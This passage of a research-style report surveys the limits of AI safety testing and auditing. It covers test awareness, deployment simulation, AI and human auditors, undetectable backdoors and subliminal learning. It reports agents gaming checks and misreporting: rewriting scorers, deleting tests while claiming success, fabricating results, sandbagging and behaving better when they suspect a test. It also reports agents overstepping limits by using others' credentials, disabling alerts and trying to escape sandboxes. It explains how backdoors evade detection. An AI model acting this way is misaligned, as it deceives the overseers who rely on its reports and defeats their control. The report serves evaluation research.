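Metagaming seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures are far below the 4.6% to 23.5% in Hsu and Arnesen's real cases, but the studies measured different things. Hsu and Arnesen looked only at situations comparable to their test, in which an agent had encountered something like a warning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya sampled traffic more broadly, studied different models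 and counted only cases that a person had confirmed.

### Suppressing the idea of a test

Researchers with access to a model's activations can examine more than what it writes. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's system cards (its reports on testing each new model) have included experiments that suppress a model's internal representation of being tested.

A simple version of the method starts with two sets of prompts, one that looks like tests and one that looks like real use. Researchers record the model's activations on both and subtract one average from the other:

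v = average activation on test-like prompts − average activation on realistic prompts

They then subtract a multiple of v from the model's activations during a safety test. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. The subtraction made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more in some cases, so the ordinary results had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

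Subtracting v, the vector associated with suspicion of a test, from a model's activations helps to separate acting on that suspicion from writing about it, but it can also disrupt the model in other ways. Researchers can check for this by subtracting a random vector of the same size and seeing whether behaviour worsens as much. It is harder to be sure what v represents. Prompts that look like tests also tend to contain fictional companies and obvious moral dilemmas, so suppressing v may make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as less suspicious of a test.

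An experiment that finds no change is weaker evidence, because the model may recognise tests in several ways. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page summarises a later study in which metagaming appeared to draw on several overlapping processes, so suppressing one could leave the others active. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its measurements suggest, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

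### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can also remove the cues. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard. In a July 2026 post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes building tests from failures it saw in internal use. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

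That is encouraging, because it checks the tests against something outside them. But it applies to failures OpenAI had already noticed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that if a developer keeps turning the misbehaviour it catches into tests and then improves the model's scores on them, it may end up selecting for misbehaviour it does not catch.

A test that seems real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to test them. A developer that reuses a test to compare generations may therefore be measuring changes both in how models behave and in how easily they recognise the test.

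### Replaying real conversations

A more thorough approach is to use real conversations as the test. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take conversations that users had with a recent model, and remove identifying details.
2. Keep the conversation up to a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply.
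3. Count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears in the replies.
4. After release, make the same count in real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports results for four models in the GPT-5 series, based on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Where the rate of a problem changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, close to chance. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at data from real use, so they could not adjust them afterwards. They made the comparisons for the other three models after the real results were known.

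The method also made tests harder for the model to recognise. When researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it identified standard safety tests as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the time, but it labelled the simulations as tests about as often as it did real traffic. This makes the first bracket in the formula nearly zero, so the gap should be small even if the model's behaviour depends heavily on whether it suspects a test.

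Reading the simulated replies can also uncover problems that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 habitually used its browser tool as a calculator and told users it had run a web search. The researchers concluded that a simulation would have revealed this before release.

The 92% figure covers only the direction of large changes, and a forecast can get the direction right while being far off on the rate. Forecasts can also miss rare failures, since a failure that happens once in ten million replies has only about a 12% chance of appearing at all in 1.3 million. Past conversations reflect what people asked of an older model, so they may not include the new tasks that people try once a more capable one is available.

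Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If the agent does something that the original model didn't do, the old record contains no tool response, so testers have to simulate one. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these simulated responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested, even when the conversation itself was real.

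User conversations are private, and usually only the developer has them. In a follow-up post, OpenAI researchers asked whether outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. However, the users in a public collection may differ from a company's customers, and later models may have been trained on the conversations.

### What each measurement can show

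Hsu and Arnesen compared tests directly with real use, which is one way to find out how far the tests can be trusted. OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the warnings test still tended to do better in real use. The test may therefore still be useful for ranking models even though it gives the wrong rate for each of them, but a ranking of six models is limited evidence. OpenAI has started to track the gap between test results and real use directly.

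OpenAI groups its measurements into three types: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and audits in which AI agents search for misbehaviour. The table shows what each can and cannot establish.

| Approach | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known problem is getting better or worse from one model to the next | Unknown problems, or the rate in real use if the model recognises the test |
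| Observation during training and use | What models do across a much wider range of real tasks | Failures that no monitor flags, or situations that have not yet come up |
| Auditing agents | That a failure is possible, including some that fixed tests and ordinary use do not reveal | How often the failure happens in real use, or that no others exist |

Infobae reports that the auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. But an audit depends on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains in its summary of the post. An audit may find nothing only because the auditors didn't look hard enough or in the right place. Auditors also create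 artificial situations, so a model may recognise an audit too.

OpenAI argues that the three approaches together give stronger evidence than any one alone. They partly make up for each other's limits, because an audit can discover a failure, a fixed test can track it from one model to the next, and observation can show how often it happens in use. But all three depend on a person or program being able to tell that the model has done something wrong. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched off the alerts.

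## Failures that reviewers do not recognise

A person can approve a failure that is visible on their screen. In a case from Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a user asked a coding agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, then told the user "Integration Tests Converted".

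A reviewer can read that announcement in a few seconds, but has to compare the tests before and after the change to find the missing one. Zhang found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

Reviewers often read the agent's account before they look at its work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which found that reviewers who read the agent's explanation tend to accept its stated intent. Reviewers also have little time. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week.

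Sometimes the finished work contains no sign of the problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. In one task, two AI judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, and the evidence for all 41 was in the record of the run, not in the visible code. For instance, an agent that tries many versions and keeps whichever happens to score best can end up with ordinary code.

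A correct answer can hide a failure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined answers that a benchmark had marked as passes. The model GPT-Sol reached 10 of its 21 passes without doing the work, compared with 1 of 22 for Opus. Across all runs, the most common failure was fabrication, in which the agent gave a correct value that did not appear in anything it had run or read.

More time helps less when the work is beyond the reviewer's skill. A reviewer who can't follow an argument has to judge it by other signs, such as whether it sounds confident and consistent. Those signs are useful as long as good work has them more often than bad work does, but training an AI system can remove that difference.

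### Training on approval

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the original model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of a wrong answer because it is persuasive, training rewards persuasiveness.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the answers before and after:

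1. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes and access to the text.
2. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Reviewers had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

The 35 reading reviewers were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the ten programming reviewers were students with Python experience. None knew whether an answer was produced before or after the training. Wen and colleagues used two different reward models for the reading task.

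| Task | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong answers that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With two possible answers, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the reviewers in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

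In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming task rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, they could pass every one, and they were also harder to read, which left reviewers more dependent on their tests. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not putting in less effort.

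*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) attributes much of the effect to major bugs in the training. The training code cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, to 482 tokens, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. When the critics repeated the version with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer model that could read them, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the other two versions or the human reviews. The original team replied that many developers cut long texts, and that real reviewers don't have time to read every source either.

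The study is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does, although its critics accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The problems with the training don't affect the figures from before RLHF, when reviewers with a few minutes per answer approved between 30% and 47% of the models' wrong answers.

### Reviewers with more time and AI help

Reviewers in a later study had far better conditions and still missed most of the faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people judged whether research projects contained deliberate faults. For each project they had 90 minutes, the full record of the work, AI assistants and the means to run experiments. If shown one faulty and one honest project, they would have rated the faulty one more suspicious about 59% of the time,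 which is not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified a fault in 17% of the cases where they could have.

Finding one fault did not lead the auditors to the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious fault, but none found two others that mattered just as much. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the faults without running any experiments, but its lead over the human auditors could be due to chance because there were so few projects.

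One researcher created all the faults and tried to hide them, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to find. Combining two human audits raised the average score for identifying faults from 21.9% to 33.9%, with half credit for partial answers. The higher score assumes that someone can pick out the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones the auditors also offered.

### AI auditors and false alarms

AI models can at least read far more than people can. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, a pilot study published in a newsletter, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled. At a false alarm rate of 5% on clean logs, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

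Some of the hacks were easy to recognise. In one log, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that the work always passed, and explained the plan in its reasoning. The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial, because researchers had told a model to do badly and then removed the instruction from its reasoning. These cases do not show how well the auditors would do with a model that did not disclose what it was doing.

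OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a detection rate of about 98% for reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on how common the misbehaviour is as well as on the auditor. An auditor that caught 98% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean logs would produce this ratio if about 3.3% of logs contained a hack. If hacks were rarer, the same auditor would produce more false alarms for each catch.

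Let p be the share of logs that contain misbehaviour, r the share of those that the auditor catches (its recall), and f the share of clean logs that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose an auditor reads a million logs with 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, which is better than the 5% setting in the pilot.

| Logs with misbehaviour | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
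|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the last row, the auditor misses only two of the 100 bad logs, but someone has to check about 10,000 alarms to find the other 98. At thirty a week, that would take more than six years. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Shenoy and colleagues similarly calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of those their human auditors flagged would be real cases.

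An auditor can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed failures. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), one AI auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A tuned version that examined only selected actions detected 72.8% and flagged 5.9%. If one run in 10,000 were unsafe, the tuned version would catch about nine fewer unsafe runs per million runs and raise about 59,000 fewer false alarms.

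Some false alarms occur when an agent tries honestly and fails, because a failed attempt can look like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at telling the two apart. But the study's preset target still allowed a monitor to flag up to one in five honest failures.

A second auditor could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, it would reduce the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and keep 96 of the 98 real ones. But two AI models may well misjudge the same logs, just as programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs. People can also start with the most suspicious cases. In an Anthropic experiment with three deliberately flawed models, an AI auditor working alone exposed only one, and a person who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts found evidence of the flaws in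 the other two.

Like human reviewers, AI auditors can be misled by an agent's own account. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR used AI to read the agents' very long transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of its AI readers, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for measuring how common a behaviour is. They can measure this only if the behaviour is not too rare. An auditor with the rates above would flag 1% of logs if none were bad and 1.01% if one in 10,000 were. In the second case, if its developer believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% when it was 1%, the estimate of how many logs were bad would be about eleven times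 too high.

### Hazards that nobody asked about

A reviewer may also fail to report a problem because they were told to look for something else. In one experiment, researchers added a picture of a gorilla to a chest scan, and 83% of the radiologists searching the scan for lung nodules failed to report it, though many of them had looked straight at it.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for the same effect in AI models. The main test used 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. Four models received each case with three different instructions. One asked for all clinically significant findings, one for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and one for the nodule and nothing else.

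| Model | Reported the danger when asked for all findings | Reported it when asked to work up the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% |

The models could identify the danger, since they reported it when the question was open. No model mentioned it with the third instruction, but we can learn little from that because the models were doing exactly what they were told. The responses to the request for a work-up are more informative, because that request left the models free to mention other things and is close to what a busy doctor might type.

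A similar effect appeared with images. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but reported it in nearly all cases when asked to describe everything it saw. In written driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious, the models left out fewer of them.

The radiology cases came from templates, and AI judges decided whether each answer mentioned the danger. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards. Across all seven models in the study, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one leading model nearly always reported the danger. Model size alone did not predict which models would report it.

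Shin then had a second model review the case with an open-ended brief, and it restored every omission in a test of 24 scenarios. By the rule of three, a reviewer with that record could still miss up to about 12% of omissions.

AI auditors often have a narrow brief too. Under the standard prompt in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, the auditor estimates the probability that a transcript contains reward hacking or attempts to game an evaluation. An auditor that does this perfectly may not report a customer's password in the same transcript. A second auditor with an open brief might report it, but would probably also raise more false alarms.

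### When the published grader is wrong

Automated tests don't depend on a reviewer's mood or patience, but someone has to write them. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems in which a model tries to fix real bugs and automated tests check each fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after professional developers screened every problem.

About 18 months later, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that could reject a correct fix. A test might require a function name that is not in the problem description. OpenAI then retired the benchmark, as Buntz (2026) recounts in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, but it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set was faulty.

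In another audit in 2026, OpenAI found problems with about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that had been public since September 2025. Developers had been comparing models on both sets all that time. Faults in public code have gone unnoticed for much longer.

A test that rejects correct work makes a model look worse than it is, and training on that test can teach the model the wrong lesson. Other tests give credit to models that have not done the work. Buntz describes an agent, built by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth without solving a single task. It exploited the software that ran and scored the tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites another project that found 219 distinct flaws in ten agent benchmarks.

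### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs are one kind of work that can be checked easily and reliably. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a mathematical claim and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Finding a proof can take years, but checking it needs no expert and no judgement about whether an argument sounds right. The kernel could contain a bug, so its designers keep it small enough for people to examine closely.

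A person still has to check that the formal claim is the one they meant. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the kernel will accept the proof. The claim should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An omission like this in a one-line claim is much easier to spot than an error in a thousand-line proof.

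Most tasks people give AI models, such as writing a fair summary or making a sensible diagnosis, have no formal statement to prove. But reviewers can sometimes pick out a narrow factual question within a larger task, such as whether a number in a report came from code that actually ran. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested its detector on this question by inserting correct answers into runs that had passed inspection. The detector flagged 36 of 38 answers that had no source in the run, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 that executed code had produced.

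## Failures hidden in weights or training data

White-box access exposes every weight and activation, so an auditor can look inside a model for faults that its outputs don't reveal. But weights are much harder to check than source code.

Programmers write each line of an ordinary program for a purpose, and the names, comments and specification usually record that purpose, so a faulty line conflicts with that record. A model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs scored well. Nobody chose them individually, and no document states what they should be, so an auditor can read every weight but has nothing to compare it with.

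Better analysis methods might one day make up for this. Cryptographers have asked whether any method could always find deliberately planted flaws.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is behaviour that someone builds into a model to appear only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a single word or a rule that countless inputs satisfy, such as being written in a certain style. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that blocking triggers one at a time fails against a rule, because the attacker can keep producing new inputs that satisfy it.

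*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because such alterations almost never occur by chance.

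To define "undetectable", imagine a test that examines a model and answers either "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is:

advantage = |P("backdoored" | the model has a backdoor) − P("backdoored" | the model is clean)|

A backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one more than negligibly better than guessing. Black-box undetectability applies to tests that can only query the model, while white-box undetectability applies to tests that are given a complete description of it, including all the weights.

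The black-box construction relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

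This construction works for any model, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. The construction leaves the check visible in the model's description, so an auditor with white-box access might notice it. Even then, the auditor could not find an input that triggers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues show white-box undetectability using a kind of model whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the model honestly on the bank's data. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A second version uses another common type of network and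 relies on the assumed difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

Both white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model does not have. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the lattice version, where someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model more effectively than inputs made with the key.

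Bogdanov and colleagues prove a related result for networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets the model's maker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do. If the first layer compresses n input values into m, even a test with unlimited computing time has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling a backdoored network from a clean one. With a million input values and 100 first-layer outputs, that is about 1%.

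The proof requires that the first layer is random and fixed, that later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Developers normally train the first layer of large language models too, so the theorem does not cover these models. Other researchers have proved a white-box result that does cover language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the clean models in that proof must contain scrambled programs.

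### Catching a trigger as it arrives

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a class of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
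2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender who guesses wins half the time, and can do better because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, so the defender could only guess.

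*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method called "distillation plus ensembling" that a defender with unlimited computing time can use. The defender trains several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers, and takes a majority vote on the input in question. If the suspect model disagrees with the vote, the input is probably the trigger. If the backdoor alters one answer in a million, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 99.9% chance of containing no altered ones, so the new models mostly learn the original function.

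To learn from the sample, the defender also needs it to be large compared with the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function producing every possible pattern of answers. The sample must also be small compared with 1/ε, so both conditions can hold only if ε is much smaller than 1/(VC dimension). Christiano and colleagues prove that no defence can do substantially better. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so with a billion parameters ε would have to be far below one in a billion.

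The method can take an impractical amount of time, so the paper also asks what a defender can do quickly.

| Class of functions | Can a defender with limited computing time win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
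| Boolean circuits of moderate size | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Boolean circuits of moderate size with few layers | Unknown |

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long series, which an ordinary input rarely follows. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one that is 30 questions deep. The defender counts the questions for each input and raises an alarm if there are too many.

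Boolean circuits are networks of simple logical operations that can express essentially anything a neural network can. The impossibility proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that if two behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker changes a circuit's answer on a single input and then scrambles the circuit.

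An attacker who can only tamper with training labels has less power. Kaneko considers a backdoor installed by training a model on examples labelled according to a secret rule. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. So any rule that is easy to install this way can also feasibly be reconstructed. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule was easy both to install and to reconstruct. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

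The result would be most useful after an attack, when investigators have already collected some triggers, which the weights do not supply. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting or removing a backdoor. The proof does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

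### Flaws that nobody planted

Most of the failures in this report did not involve an attacker. If the coding agent learned to claim success during training, nobody designed that habit to withstand inspection. The impossibility theorems show that no efficient method can catch every possible backdoor if their cryptographic assumptions hold, but they don't estimate how hard it is to find a typical accidental failure.

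ARC is interested in deceptive alignment, in which an AI system could behave well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Such a system would resemble a backdoored model whose trigger is any sign that training is over. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled circuit in its proof. But it considers looser scrambling much more plausible, since most trained networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them.

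The positive results may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident either. The trigger is random in the game, but in deceptive alignment it would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. Distillation is also a form of training, so the models it produces might acquire the same flaw for the same reasons. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how a model arrives at an answer, such as the question count for decision trees, but they have few examples.

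Unlike the defender in the game, accident investigators may be able to see how the model was trained. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily spot the trigger. ARC suggests that training records could help in a similar way. That makes access to training data and internal documents valuable even to an auditor who already has the weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

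Training data can be hard to interpret too. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. It occurs in distillation, which many developers use to make smaller or cheaper models by training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher".

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers 30,000 times. After removing any answers that weren't properly formatted numbers, they trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction. A control student learned from numbers that an uninstructed copy had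 written. The researchers then asked both students for their favourite animal.

The numbers raised the student's preference for many of the animals, as in the original study. The effect was stronger for politicians. When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

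Looking at the data would not have revealed much. For the panda preference, a simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing the teacher's sequences from the control sequences, where guessing would score 0.5. A more powerful classifier might do better.

The effect was uneven, however. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them. Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral8B showed almost none, for reasons that van der Weijden and colleagues could not identify. A tester might also notice that, after training on the animal data, the share of Qwen's replies that properly answered the question fell from about 99% to about 50%.

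Other researchers have found the effect in more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new tasks, all with one Qwen model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models also acquire traits similar to the teacher's, and that a similar trait often strengthens more than the original. A tester who checks only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss the main change.

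### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, the effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theorem helps to explain why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

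student's change = η JᵀJΔ

Here η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's first step moves its weights partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's outputs on those examples have changed at all, whatever the examples are about. A student that starts from a different model has a different J, so the product could be positive or negative.

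*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasises that the theorem covers only one step close to the shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, so Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the alignment lasts in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had no role in the task. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to imitate only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised real digits 55% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

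The student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, the average was 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still imitated the three outputs as well as before. Developers could hardly use this as a general remedy, because they would need to know which trait to block before they could calculate the component.

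Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside language models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations with and without the teacher's instruction, much as researchers do to find a model's representation of being tested. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. This may explain why traits rarely pass between different models, which represent the same idea in different ways. But the trait transferred only when the researchers used low-rank training, which restricts how the weights can change, and not when they trained all the weights freely.

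Early experiments cited in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggested that a developer could also destroy the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text in the data. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that someone who deliberately hides a preference in training data can make it pass between different base models and survive 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected the preference.

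### What published training data can reveal

Publishing a model's training data lets outsiders look for problems visible in it. For the coding agent, that might be enough to explain the false reports.

It would not rule out a hidden influence. Suppose the developer trained the agent on logs from an older agent that tended to overclaim, but first deleted every log that contained a false report. If both agents started from the same base model, the remaining logs might still pass on the habit, even though every report in them is true. This is only a possibility, because most of the experiments above concern favourite animals and similar preferences. But Kitkana and Arora note that the original study found misaligned behaviour could transfer too.

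Outsiders would therefore need to know where the data came from as well as what it contains. The most useful facts would be which model wrote each part, what instructions that model had, and which base model it shared with the student. If the base model were public too, researchers could train one copy on the published data and another on similar data from an unaltered model, then compare how the two behave. They would still have to choose which behaviours to test. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method for finding and blocking hidden traits that nobody has specified in advance, but its evidence so far comes from deliberately created traits in one small model.

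### How much of a behaviour researchers can explain

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its outputs from its weights and activations. A study by Blank and colleagues shows how researchers judge whether such an explanation is complete. They added the student's vector to the original model and found that the trait appeared without any training. They then reset the trained student's activations along that direction to the original model's values, which removed more than half of the trait.

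One way to express the result is as a share:

share explained = (rate with the trait − rate after removal) / (rate with the trait − rate in the original model)

Suppose the original model names cats in 5% of its answers, and the student does so in 60% before the vector is removed and 25% after. The vector accounts for 35 of the 55 percentage points, or about 64%. The rest might come from other parts of the model or from imperfections in the measurement.

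Blank and colleagues worked with small open models, knew which trait to look for, and had an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. The experiments in Anthropic's system cards involve much larger models but also start from a particular idea, such as the model's sense that it is being tested, so they can't show that the model has no other flaws.

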